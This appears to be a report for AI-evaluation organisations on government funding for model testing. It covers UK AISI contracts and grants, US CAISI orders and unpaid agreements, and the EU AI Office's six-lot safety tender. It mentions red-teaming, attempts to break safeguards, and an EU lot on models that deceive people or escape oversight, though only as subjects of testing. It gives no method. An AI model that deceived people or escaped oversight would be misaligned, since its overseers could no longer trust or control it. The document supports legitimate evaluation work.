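| Who could lead | UK organisations | Universities and nonprofits worldwide | Universities, nonprofits and companies worldwide |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 100 in the first three months | Over 800 |
| Winners | 20 | Not named | 60 |
| Further rounds | Promised, none apparent | None announced | Promised for summer 2026, now unlikely this year |

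### The Evaluation Sourcing Fund

Smarter Society, a small London company, won the £2.3 million contract to administer AISI's fund for outside evaluations. The fund's name appears in Stotles' *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration* but not in the notice on Contracts Finder (2025). DSIT published that notice in October 2025, six months after the contract ended. The notice also gives a value range of up to £5.3 million, with no explanation.

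Smarter Society's contract was for running the fund, so it doesn't identify who built the tests. The most likely place to find them is a bounty programme that the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in the same months, which paid for finished work that met published criteria. This connection is an inference, because AISI's call didn't mention Smarter Society or the fund. But both aimed to add outside tests to AISI's collection, and the bounty's submission deadline was 15 March 2025, about two weeks before Smarter Society's contract ended.

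AISI asked for tests of what AI systems can do on their own, such as whether a system could copy itself across the internet. It also wanted to buy or license agent scaffolding, the tools and prompts that help a model work through a long task. The scaffolding had to run in Inspect, AISI's evaluation software.

Applicants first submitted only a design, which AISI's technical staff reviewed. Those who advanced were due £2,000 for computing costs to build the test, and then had to submit the finished version. AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for a successful task, or £3,000 to £15,000 in total, with more for exceptional work. At those rates, a typical task would take 30 to 75 hours.

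These terms suit an individual researcher better than an organisation with salaries and rent to pay. An evaluator that spent 75 hours on a test that AISI rejected would have received £2,000 towards computing costs and nothing for its time. AISI also offered no regular payment for keeping a test up to date, although tests need revision as models improve.

AISI extended the deadline for designs by two weeks because of high interest. The number of tests it accepted and the amount it paid for them are not public. If the whole £2.3 million had gone to builders, it would have paid for about 150 tests at £15,000 or about 770 at £3,000. The real number must be lower, since Smarter Society presumably took a fee and the scaffolding may have come out of the same budget. Anyone could use a freedom of information request to ask DSIT how much Smarter Society passed on, to how many builders, and for how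 many accepted tests.

### How many grant winners test models

AISI published the titles and leaders of all 20 Systemic projects, so it's possible to sort them roughly by subject.

| What the project does | Number | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or assesses AI models and agents | 3 | Oxford (agents that operate computers), Southampton (models that work out where a photo was taken), King's College London (cooperation between AI agents) |
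| Studies how AI agents behave | 2 | Edinburgh (games), Leeds (telecoms) |
| Develops safer or more secure AI | 3 | Imperial (confidential computing), Oxford (reliability of information), Oxford (decision theory) |
| Studies AI's use and effects in workplaces, services and society | 12 | Includes the Alan Turing Institute (disinformation), Nottingham (learning from incidents), Ulster (court decisions) and Coventry (self-driving cars) |

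Judging by their titles, three of the 20 winning projects test models on a strict count, and five do on a generous one. Titles are weak evidence, and some of the other projects may involve testing. The titles also don't show whether the researchers used the most advanced models or cheaper ones that are easier to run.

Universities lead 17 of the 20 projects. The other three leaders are the Alan Turing Institute, the health-technology company Newton's Tree, and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. None of the leaders is a specialist AI evaluator of the kind that wins AISI's testing contracts.

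AISI described three of the Alignment Project winners in its announcement to show their range. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system designed to be safe. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, and physicists and AI researchers at Stanford are trying to make training more predictable. None of these projects is mainly about testing. Three examples are too few to indicate what share of the 60 winners are working on tests, but the scheme was for ways to reduce the risks from misaligned AI, so a proposal for a test alone would have fitted poorly.

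Grants have been a small source of income for university groups that test models. If all three Systemic projects on the strict count received the maximum, they got £600,000 in total, less than Deloitte's single contract for chemistry and biology tests. There is no published evidence that nonprofits or firms whose main business is testing have received grants from AISI. The Challenge Fund is the most likely exception, and a list of its winners could change these conclusions considerably.

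### Where applicants lose out

Many overseas evaluators could not lead a bid for the AI Safety Institute's (AISI's) *Systemic Safety Grants* because the call required a UK-based host. Foreign partners could receive no more than 30% of the total, or £60,000 of a £200,000 grant. The money went to the UK host, which had to check its foreign partners and pay them. AISI dropped the rule for the two later schemes but might bring it back, so evaluators abroad should check each new call. They should also check whether the "further academic grant programs" that AISI expects will be open to nonprofits outside universities.

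Grants don't always cover the full cost of the work. The Systemic scheme usually paid subcontractors 80% of full economic cost, which includes a share of buildings and administration as well as direct spending. A subcontractor with £50,000 of costs would get £40,000. The Alignment Project pays 100% of eligible costs, but the recipient must cover anything AISI considers ineligible, and staff need to keep time records to prove what they spent on the project.

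Delays can be just as expensive. The Systemic rules allowed extensions only in exceptional circumstances and made recipients pay for any overrun. Funders could also suspend payments if the quarterly progress reports were late or poor. The Alignment Project was more flexible about start dates, but AISI recommended only four to six months for the projects it funded directly. A team that still had to hire someone could lose much of that time unless its plan allowed for recruitment.

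Some applicants counted on follow-on funding that didn't come. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) said it would invite bids for larger projects after the initial *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, and its guidance described a second phase that would build on their results. It doesn't seem to have opened that phase, and by 2025 it was encouraging unsuccessful Systemic applicants to try the Alignment Project. AISI's grant pages don't explain what happened to the other £4.5 million. Some of it may have gone into the Challenge Fund, which opened a month after the Systemic projects were due to start.

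An evaluator that takes a 12-month grant should plan to finish something useful in that time, and work out before hiring who will pay the new staff afterwards.

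## Working with the US centre: orders, market notices and unpaid agreements

CAISI buys much less outside testing than its British counterpart, AISI. CAISI's best-documented order to an evaluator is worth $331,800, whereas the testing contracts DSIT has published for AISI total about £7.5 million. More organisations, including some of the best-known evaluators, work with CAISI under unpaid agreements.

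### From market notice to paid order

NIST's purchasing division signs CAISI's purchases, and it often starts with a sources-sought notice, a form of market research. The notice describes something NIST may want to buy and asks organisations to explain in a few pages whether they could supply it. NIST pays nothing for the replies and doesn't promise to buy. Replying can still be worthwhile, because NIST uses the answers to plan the purchase, including whether to reserve it for small businesses.

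In *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), a sources-sought notice for CAISI, NIST warned that it would assume unlimited rights to any technical data that respondents hadn't marked as proprietary or restricted. An evaluator that describes an unpublished test in its reply should mark those passages or leave out the details.

NIST next publishes a solicitation, the formal request for offers, on SAM, the federal government's free site for contract opportunities. Suppliers must also register there, which can take weeks, so it's best to register well before a deadline. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that won the $331,800 order, had registered in March 2023, more than two years earlier, according to Sweetspot's *SECUREBIO INC*, a commercial profile built from federal data.

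NIST can then sign an ordinary contract or a basic ordering agreement. Agencies use a basic ordering agreement when they don't yet know how much they will need or at what price, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*. Evaluators that hold one may have to compete with one another for each order.

NIST's notice titles describe the work better than DSIT's do, but NIST files the notices under broad categories such as "other scientific and technical consulting". It also uses whatever name the centre had at the time, so a search of the descriptions needs to include all three names.

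### The chemical and biological agreements

On 22 April 2025 NIST gave advance notice that it wanted suppliers to develop tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. The final deadline for quotations was 17 June. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* describes a competition open to all, run under a simplified procedure for commercial services. NIST amended the solicitation four times, and the last amendment changed the statement of work, so a bidder that didn't check for updates could have answered an outdated specification.

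Bidders also took a political risk. Under President Trump's cost-cutting order, NIST couldn't award anything without approvals that it hadn't yet obtained. It reserved the right to cancel and said it would not cover bidding costs if it did.

The approvals evidently came through. On 14 August 2025 NIST awarded agreements to five organisations:

- Battelle Memorial Institute, a research nonprofit in Ohio
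- Deloitte Consulting, the American arm of the firm that won AISI's chemistry and biology contracts
- Frontier Design Group, a company in Virginia
- SecureBio, in Cambridge, Massachusetts
- Signature Science, a Texas company owned by the Southwest Research Institute.

The agreements ran for a year from 18 August 2025, and NIST could extend them four times, to August 2030. It isn't clear whether NIST extended them when the first year ended in August 2026.

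NIST's $3 million ceiling appears to cover all five holders together, since NIST calls it the total for the agreements and Signature Science (2025) describes orders "under a $3M ceiling". Federal Compass lists the whole $3 million under SecureBio, probably because each holder's record repeats the shared total. Split evenly, a shared ceiling would allow each holder $120,000 a year for five years, less than the cost of one full-time researcher. A separate ceiling for each holder would allow $15 million in all, more than CAISI's annual budget.

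### SecureBio's order and other paid work

NIST placed its order with SecureBio on 17 October 2025, almost six months after the first notice and two months after the agreement. Federal Compass records the $331,800 as an obligation, money the government has legally committed but may not yet have paid. The award data don't describe what SecureBio had to deliver. At a full cost of $200,000 a year per person, the order would pay for about 20 months of one researcher's time. Sweetspot lists the order as SecureBio's only federal award.

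It's unclear whether the other four holders have received orders. Signature Science announced its agreement on 21 October, four days after SecureBio's order, and didn't mention an order of its own. It used the announcement to advertise laboratory uplift studies and red-teaming, in which specialists play malicious users and try to get harmful help from a model. An agreement can help a supplier find other customers even if NIST never orders anything. Suppliers on Britain's RM6200 list, however, need written consent to publicise an award.

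Anyone can look for further orders by agreement number in USAspending, the government's free database of federal spending. Battelle's agreement is 1333ND25GNB100001 and SecureBio's is 1333ND25GNB100004. NIST listed the holders alphabetically, so the other three probably have the numbers ending in 2, 3 and 5. Each order has its own number, with an F where the agreement has a G (SecureBio's is 1333ND26FNB100001), and the database links it to the agreement.

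Other parts of the US government also pay for AI testing, sometimes on a larger scale. In 2024 the Defense Department gave Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data to AI developers, a one-year contract to work out how to test the department's language models, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. In December 2025 NIST announced $20 million, twice CAISI's annual budget, for the nonprofit MITRE to set up two centres, one for AI in manufacturing and one for AI in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The centres will do some evaluation, but their main job is to get AI tools into use. A specialist evaluator would have to approach MITRE for a part in the work.

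### Two notices with no confirmed award

Before the centre was first renamed, in June 2025, NIST published a sources-sought notice for tests of how well AI models can write software and do AI research. Skill at AI research matters because a model that has it might speed up the development of its successors. Suppliers could offer automatically scored benchmarks, tasks with data on human performance (such as how long an expert takes), methods for running the evaluations, or any combination of these. OrangeSlices AI's *NIST Sources Sought* reproduces the text.

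The work would have suited specialist evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit known for measuring the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own. Timing human experts is expensive, and NIST was willing to consider suppliers who did only that. It isn't clear whether NIST later issued a solicitation or signed a contract.

In the hosting notice, from March 2026, NIST wanted a different kind of supplier: a company to run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so that CAISI could test them. The company would have to make new models available within a few business days of release, keep no record of CAISI's queries, and use only infrastructure in the United States. It would also have to let CAISI send raw prompts without the formatting that chat products normally add.

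The first version of the notice set a deadline of 10 March, as Hansen reported for the trade outlet MeriTalk. NIST posted a revised version that day and extended the deadline to 16 March. It hoped to request quotations by the end of March and award a contract by the end of June, but it is unclear whether it did either. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April, but it may have used an existing supplier or government computers to run the model.

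| Planned purchase | First notice | Known outcome | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological tests | Advance notice, April 2025 | Five agreements in August 2025 and an order to SecureBio in October | $331,800 ordered, under a $3 million ceiling |
| Tests of AI research and software ability | Sources-sought notice, before June 2025 | Not clear | Not clear |
| Hosting open-weight models | Sources-sought notice, March 2026 | Award planned by June 2026, not confirmed | Not clear |

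Evaluators shouldn't plan their staffing around a sources-sought notice. Even when NIST went on to buy, most winners had no confirmed order two months later.

### Working unpaid under a CRADA

Under a CRADA, both sides can contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property. The partner can also pay the federal laboratory, but the laboratory can't legally pay the partner. Because the government isn't buying anything, NIST doesn't have to hold a competition, and an evaluator can propose a project at any time.

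CAISI's partnership with OpenMined on confidential testing is the clearest example, and NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) confirms that it is a CRADA. The two want to keep the model, the test and the data confidential. OpenMined contributes its software, including PySyft, which lets a researcher analyse data held by someone else without receiving a copy. NIST gave less detail about CAISI's contribution, but said the research would inform voluntary standards and guidance on measuring AI.

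Developers don't want to hand over unreleased models, and evaluators don't want to reveal held-out tests. If the method works, an evaluator could get a score without seeing the model, and the developer wouldn't see the questions. OpenMined would also benefit, since developers may be more willing to use software that a government institute has tried.

In February 2025, Scale AI announced an agreement with the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, that it hoped would bring in customers. The two would develop tests together, and any developer could then pay Scale to run them and choose whether to share the results with government institutes. Scale argued that this would save governments from building their own testing facilities. FedScoop described Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf, a valuable credential to show clients. The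 arrangement is awkward, however, because developers that buy Scale's training data would also be paying it to test their models. Scale didn't mention any payment from the institute. When it later cited the partnership as a model for US policy, it didn't say how many developers had used the service.

CAISI's gains are easier to identify. In a presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed access to private benchmarks, access to company data that helps it track the spread of AI, and the ability to share benchmarks that CAISI has improved. Sharing improved benchmarks may also help the evaluator, which could get back a better version of its own test. If an evaluator lends CAISI a private test and wants to know how the newest models score on it, it should ask for those scores in the joint work plan, because results on unreleased models are confidential between CAISI and the developer.

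An unpaid agreement costs an evaluator $100,000 a year if a researcher whose full cost is $200,000 a year spends half their time on it. Scale, which can treat the cost as marketing, and universities with salaried staff can afford this more easily. A small nonprofit is probably better off limiting the agreement to work it already has funding for, such as lending a finished test.

### Which evaluators have agreements

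NIST's presentation groups CRADAs with "DTAs", most likely data transfer agreements, which cover data sharing but not joint research. It doesn't show which organisation has which type of agreement. Of the organisations in the table, only OpenMined definitely has its own CRADA.

| Organisation | What it is | Agreement with CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMined | Nonprofit that makes software for working with private data | CRADA, announced 27 March 2026 |
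| Scale AI | Training-data company with a research arm that tests models | CRADA or DTA; joint work since February 2025 |
| SecureBio | Biosecurity nonprofit | CRADA or DTA, as well as its paid order |
| METR | Nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own | CRADA or DTA |
| RAND | Research institute | CRADA or DTA |
| Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois | Universities | CRADA or DTA |
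| CSIS | Washington think tank | CRADA or DTA |

NIST's list of partners includes "and more", so there are others. NIST also says more than 290 organisations have joined its AI Consortium, which uses a single shared CRADA. Consortium membership is weak evidence that an evaluator works closely with CAISI. An evaluator that mentions a CRADA with NIST may mean its own or the consortium's.

SecureBio has done both paid and unpaid work for CAISI. There's no evidence that one led to the other, though an evaluator that already shares data with CAISI's scientists presumably has a better idea of what they want to buy.

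Evaluators can also approach CAISI directly. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to fill in a short form and offered federal jobs, guest research posts and collaborations with nonprofits. The work included cyber and biology evaluations, checking whether benchmarks are statistically valid, and studies of how much AI raises productivity. The notice didn't mention paid contracts. A guest research post might suit an evaluator that wants to learn how CAISI tests models, but the evaluator would lose a staff member while the post lasted.

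### Access agreements with developers

CAISI also signs agreements with the companies whose models it tests, but for a different purpose. In its presentation, NIST classed them as memoranda of understanding. They give CAISI access to models before and after release and waive the developer's terms of service so that CAISI's staff can try to break the safeguards. In return, the developer gets the results in confidence and can use them to improve its safeguards.

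OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these agreements in August 2024. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also cover testing in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from other government agencies can take part, but NIST didn't mention outside organisations.

An evaluator with a CRADA shouldn't assume that it can use CAISI's access to unreleased models or attack a developer's safeguards. It would need its own agreement with the developer, or written confirmation that CAISI's agreement covers it. Work in classified settings would also require staff with security clearances, which may be hard to provide for a nonprofit that is small or has many foreign researchers.

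### CAISI as a customer

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the 2026 figure as "up to" $10 million, so the centre may have had less to spend. SecureBio's order was worth about 3% of one year's budget. If NIST spent the full $3 million evenly over five years, the chemical and biological agreements would use 6% of the budget each year. The four contracts used earlier to estimate AISI's outside spending were worth about 16% of its much larger budget.

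Press reports disagree about how much larger the British budget is than the American one. ABC News gives a ratio of about eight to one, which fits AISI's £60 million for 2026/27, or about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound. Other coverage puts the ratio at almost six to one, possibly because someone compared £60 million with $10 million without converting the currency, or because the AISI figure was older or partial. The ratio of eight to one is the better guide to 2026.

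CAISI may get more money. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for the bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. In July he told a hearing that the true figure would be closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed at the same hearing that CAISI could use more resources.

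An authorisation only permits Congress to spend up to a given amount. Congress must then appropriate the money, usually in a separate law each year, and it often appropriates less than it authorised. Even if Congress appropriates more money, outside evaluators might receive little of the increase. Kratsios told the hearing that CAISI needed resources to recruit talented people for temporary jobs in government, which suggests that hiring would come first. The bill also caps the number of technical experts CAISI can hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove the cap. If the cap stays while the budget grows, CAISI would have more reason to buy tests from outside, but fewer people to specify and check them.

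CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its budget. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His replacement, presumably Chris Fall, whom NIST quoted as director in May, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. A change of director doesn't cancel an order NIST has already placed. But a basic ordering agreement doesn't entitle its holder to another order, and a CRADA depends on CAISI staff having the time and permission to work on it. Evaluators with unpaid agreements are therefore more exposed to turnover than SecureBio was under its order.

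In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre, so the extent of the arrangement is uncertain. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. The centre has stopped publishing its reports, which has added to this concern. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

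CAISI could become a richer customer but a less independent one. An evaluator can reasonably ask who will see the results, and whether that includes White House staff, before it lends CAISI a private test or accepts an order.

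## Bidding for the EU AI Office's safety tender

In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office sought outside help with testing AI models through one large tender, "Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety". Its estimated value was €9.08 million, or about £7.9 million at €1.15 to the pound, slightly more than the total of AISI's published testing contracts. The AI Office needed the help because only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

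### From early notice to deadline

The Commission gave early notice of the tender in May 2025 and let organisations sign up for updates. It published the full call on 10 July, according to licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a Romanian listing of public tenders. Bids were due 46 days later, on 25 August, and most of that time fell in the Brussels summer holidays. An evaluator that started looking for partners in May had more than three months. Others started much later, and one bid-writing company scheduled a webinar for 18 August to help AI safety organisations find partners.

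Werner (2025), in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, gives the closing time as 16:00 CET. Brussels is an hour ahead of CET in August, so the deadline could be 16:00 or 17:00 Brussels time. The Commission rejects late bids, so bidders should work to the earlier time when a deadline is ambiguous.

The tender was an open procedure, and bidders had to register on the Commission's Funding and Tenders portal to get a participant number. They could ask questions through an online Q&A, but the Commission normally publishes its answers to everyone, so it's wise to word questions without revealing the bidder's plans.

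The Romanian listing gives an estimated value of €9.33 million, €250,000 more than the early notice. The Commission may have raised its estimate between May and July. The values below add up to the early notice's figure.

### What the six lots cover

| Lot | Subject | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence: finding security holes and carrying out attacks | €2 million |
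| 3 | Loss of control: models that deceive people or escape oversight | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation: persuading or deceiving people to their cost | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks: discrimination, threats to free speech and other harms that build up across society | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

Lots 1 to 5 share most of their tasks, in differing amounts, according to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice. The work starts with workshops where the contractor and the AI Office agree on a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to harm.

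Suppose the cyber contractor chooses a ransomware attack on a hospital. The workshop might divide the attack into finding a weakness, getting in and spreading through the network, and then ask experts at which stage criminals most often fail today. It would also set a threshold at which the AI Office would treat the risk as serious, such as a model completing the hardest stage without human help in half of its attempts.

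The contractor then needs tests that show whether a model has crossed the threshold. It writes some of them for the Commission, which keeps them private, and fits existing public tests into the risk model. It also writes a reference procedure and a template for reporting results, because a model's score can change a great deal with the number of attempts, the tools it can use and the time it gets. If the AI Office tested two developers' models under different conditions, the developer with the worse result would have clear grounds to complain.

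The AI Office can also order red-teaming and uplift studies on demand. This is probably the hardest task for a small evaluator to staff, because it can't keep virologists waiting for an order that may not come. The last shared task is to brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and ways to elicit more of a model's capabilities. Research institutes that don't run tests themselves could do this well.

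The Lot 6 contractor provides the software and cloud support for running tests, particularly tests where a model acts as an agent, for instance by using a browser or an operating system. The other contractors will presumably have to make their tests run on this software. If so, they'll depend on a supplier they didn't choose and can't instruct.

### Who won

The Commission awarded contracts in late 2025, according to The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* (2026), so the process took about four months at most. Several winners announced their awards the following February.

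| Lot | Known contractors | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp | Price |
| 2. Cyber offence | Capgemini (lead), Wavestone, LNE | Price, date of award |
| 3. Loss of control | Probably METR, Epoch AI and Equistamp | Price, who leads, whether they bid together |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor | Price, who leads |
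| 5. Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford | Price |
| 6. Agent-testing software | Not clear | Price, winner |

Lot 1 went to a consortium of specialists led by FAR.AI, an American nonprofit. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes how the members divide the work. FAR.AI is responsible for AI safety research and red-teaming, SecureBio for biological threats, and SaferAI for governance and risk modelling. The subcontractors include the research institute GovAI, which models threats; Nemesys Insights, which provides expertise on CBRN weapons; and Equistamp, which does the engineering for the tests. The contract lasts three years.

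SecureBio has four jobs within that contract (SecureBio, 2026). It will adapt its existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, to the Commission's risk framework, and write new ones to fill the gaps. It will also check quality, partly by measuring how well human experts do on the same questions, and build software for running the biology tests. SecureBio described this as its second major government contract for such tests, after its order from CAISI. An evaluator that has already written a test for its own research can sell adaptations of it to several governments, which is much cheaper than writing a new one for each.

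Technopolis, a consultancy, had already helped the AI Office prepare the first Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that shows developers how to comply with the Act. Its new project began with a meeting in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) describes the subject as sociotechnical risk modelling and evaluation, which matches Lot 5. The partners include TNO, a large Dutch research organisation, and Algorithm Audit, a small nonprofit, so small groups could take part in the lot under a consultancy's lead.

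ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* describes the remaining confirmed consortium, whose tasks match Lot 2's. Capgemini and Wavestone are consulting firms, and the Laboratoire National de Métrologie et d'Essais (LNE) is France's national measurement and testing laboratory.

The evidence on Lot 3 is less direct. The Irish Times found procurement records showing that the Commission had hired METR, Epoch AI and Equistamp. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, is to support the regulators' work on loss of control, which the records say "may result in large-scale safety or security threats". The newspaper didn't name the tender, but the subject and date fit Lot 3. Equistamp's contract could also relate to its work on Lot 1 or to Lot 6, which needs the kind of engineering Equistamp does.

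FAR.AI, SecureBio and Technopolis didn't announce the price or the number of rival bids, so it's hard to tell how strong the competition was. Award notices normally give the winner, the value and the number of bids for each lot. The notice for this tender is on Tenders Electronic Daily (TED), the EU's site for public contracts, under the reference EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032. Losing bidders can also write to the Commission for the winner's price and the strengths of the winning bid, which is worth doing before the next tender.

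### Why small evaluators bid together

A bidder for an EU contract has to show that it is financially sound and has done similar work. The Commission usually sets a minimum annual turnover, which EU rules normally cap at twice the annual value of the contract. Lot 1 is worth €1.8 million over three years, or €600,000 a year, so the Commission could have required an annual turnover of up to €1.2 million. Two evaluators that each turn over €700,000 would meet that requirement if they bid together, because the Commission generally adds up a group's turnover.

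An evaluator with fewer than 15 people will generally need a partner to bid, while one with 15 to 50 might manage alone. Bidders also need to show at least one substantial earlier project. Even a large specialist would struggle to do every task in a lot, since few organisations can run laboratory studies, build software and write policy briefings.

One of the two ways to take part in someone else's bid is as a joint bidder. All joint bidders become parties to the contract, and the Commission holds them jointly and severally liable, so it can demand all of the work or all of any damages from any one of them. If FAR.AI collapsed halfway through Lot 1, the Commission could require SecureBio and SaferAI to finish the job. A small member should therefore ask for a written agreement on who pays if one of the others fails, and check its partners' accounts as carefully as the Commission does.

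A subcontractor answers only to the organisation that hired it. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp chose this safer position on Lot 1, but it gives them less control, because they have no contract with the Commission and depend on FAR.AI's consortium for work and payment. Subcontractors may still have to sign something before the bid goes in. In the same year, the Commission's digital department, which contains the AI Office, ran a tender for chatbots to answer questions about EU digital law. The specifications included model letters for subcontractors to commit themselves to the work, and similar letters for any other organisation whose money or experience the bidder relies on.

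In a joint bid the leader usually submits the documents, deals with the Commission, sends the invoices and passes on the money. This spares the other members a lot of administration, but the leader has to cover the cost from its own share or charge for the work. FAR.AI sensibly limits this burden by leading on weapons risks and doing only red-teaming on Lot 4, where another organisation handles the paperwork.

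### Bidding from outside the EU

Organisations established in the EU can bid for its contracts, as can international organisations. Organisations in other countries need a trade agreement that covers the purchase. The most useful one for American and British evaluators is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose members open certain public contracts to one another's suppliers. It doesn't cover every kind of service, so bidders have to check the section on access in each tender's specifications. The Commission can also exclude foreign suppliers on security grounds in some programmes, including the Digital Europe Programme, which is paying for the safety tender.

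The awards suggest that the Commission didn't limit this tender to European bidders. FAR.AI leads Lot 1 from the United States, with SecureBio, also American, as a full member. METR and Equistamp are American too. An evaluator outside Europe doesn't need a European office to win this kind of work, although a partner who knows EU procurement would help.

The Commission's standard rules on access apply to every member of a joint bid but not to subcontractors. An evaluator in India, which hasn't joined the WTO agreement, might therefore be able to take part as a subcontractor. However, the Commission forbids bidders to use subcontracting to get round the access rules, so giving that evaluator most of the work would be risky.

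### Declaring work for AI developers

Under EU rules, a conflict of interest affects the people who take decisions for the Commission, such as an official whose husband works for a bidder. A professional conflicting interest affects a bidder whose past or present work for others could prevent it from doing the job impartially. Evaluators with developers as clients will mostly have to worry about the second kind.

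The European Commission had bidders for the chatbot tender sign a declaration covering both. The safety tender came from the same department in the same year, so its terms were probably similar. A bidder that declares a professional interest isn't automatically excluded. The Commission decides whether the interest would harm the work and can reject the bid if so.

The Commission has been criticised for being too lenient about bidders' conflicts of interest. In 2020 it hired BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, to study how environmental and social risks should enter EU banking rules, although BlackRock invests in the banks that the rules govern. The European Ombudsman concluded that the Commission should have looked harder at BlackRock's interests and that the rules gave Commission staff too little guidance. The EU has since defined professional conflicting interests in its financial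 rules.

The Commission's decision to hire METR is the best available evidence of how it applies those rules to evaluators. The Irish Times reports that METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. The award shows that past work with developers doesn't in itself disqualify a bidder, though METR may have done that work without taking the developers' money, and it may have accepted conditions that aren't public.

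There are good reasons for this tolerance. Usually only evaluators that work with developers can access unreleased models, and a regulator that excluded all of these evaluators would lose much of the available expertise. The consultancies that might replace them also have conflicts, because many have commercial partnerships with the companies whose AI products they install.

The main difficulty arises when the AI Office wants a particular model tested. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator to test a new model for cyber risk, and the evaluator finds nothing alarming. A few months later, the AI Office doubts the developer's assurances and asks the same evaluator, now its contractor, to red-team the model. The evaluator would be checking its own work, and a worrying result would embarrass both it and the developer. The evaluator would also know the Commission's private tests while advising a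 company that has to pass them.

An evaluator can lower the risk of a conflict of interest by refusing developer contracts on the subject of its lot, or by keeping separate teams, though that is hard with 12 staff. In a consortium, another member can test the model instead if it doesn't have the same client. It's best to settle these arrangements in the bid, because the Commission's standard service contract also requires a contractor to report any new conflict promptly and lets the Commission demand further steps. A Lot 1 contractor that took on a developer as a client in 2027 would probably have to tell the AI Office.

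### Evaluators hired by developers

In 2026 the AI Office also started work on independence rules for evaluators hired by developers. Developers that sign the Code of Practice agree to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models in most cases. The code describes independent evaluators as free of financial, operational and management dependence on the developer. But it's hard to say when a paying client becomes a source of dependence, and the code doesn't distinguish between an evaluator that gets 5% of its income from one developer and one that gets 60%.

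On 12 June the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on the subject, planned for 15 July (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). Applicants had nine days to express interest. The AI Office wanted people who had carried out high-quality evaluations or written influential work on how to govern them. Members of its Network of Evaluators, drawn from participants in two earlier workshops, had a shorter application to fill in. It's unclear what requirements, if any, the AI Office has settled on since.

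The AI Office said the workshop would not cover the scientific panel, which advises the Commission on general-purpose AI, or the experts whom the Commission can appoint to evaluate a model under Article 92. The AI Act already requires both groups to be independent of every AI provider.

| Role | Who chooses the evaluator | Independence standard |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor under the safety tender | The Commission, by competition | Declaration of interests, which the Commission judges case by case |
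| Outside evaluator under the Code of Practice | The developer | No financial, operational or management dependence on that developer; details under discussion in 2026 |
| Expert appointed for an Article 92 evaluation | The Commission | Independence from every AI provider |
| Member of the scientific panel | The Commission | Independence from every AI provider |

An evaluator that also works for developers could therefore write the Commission's tests under the tender but be unsuitable to run them in a formal investigation. The tender makes this boundary less clear, because the on-demand red-teaming in Lots 1 to 5 could easily include the model of a company under suspicion. The Commission could solve this by having its own staff run the tests or by appointing different experts. Evaluators that want both kinds of work should ask the AI Office in writing where it draws the line.

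### Enforcement and later funding

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests covered safety and security, including independent outside evaluations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that makers of some of the most advanced models had received requests. If their answers fall short, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the contractors' tests would matter most at that stage.

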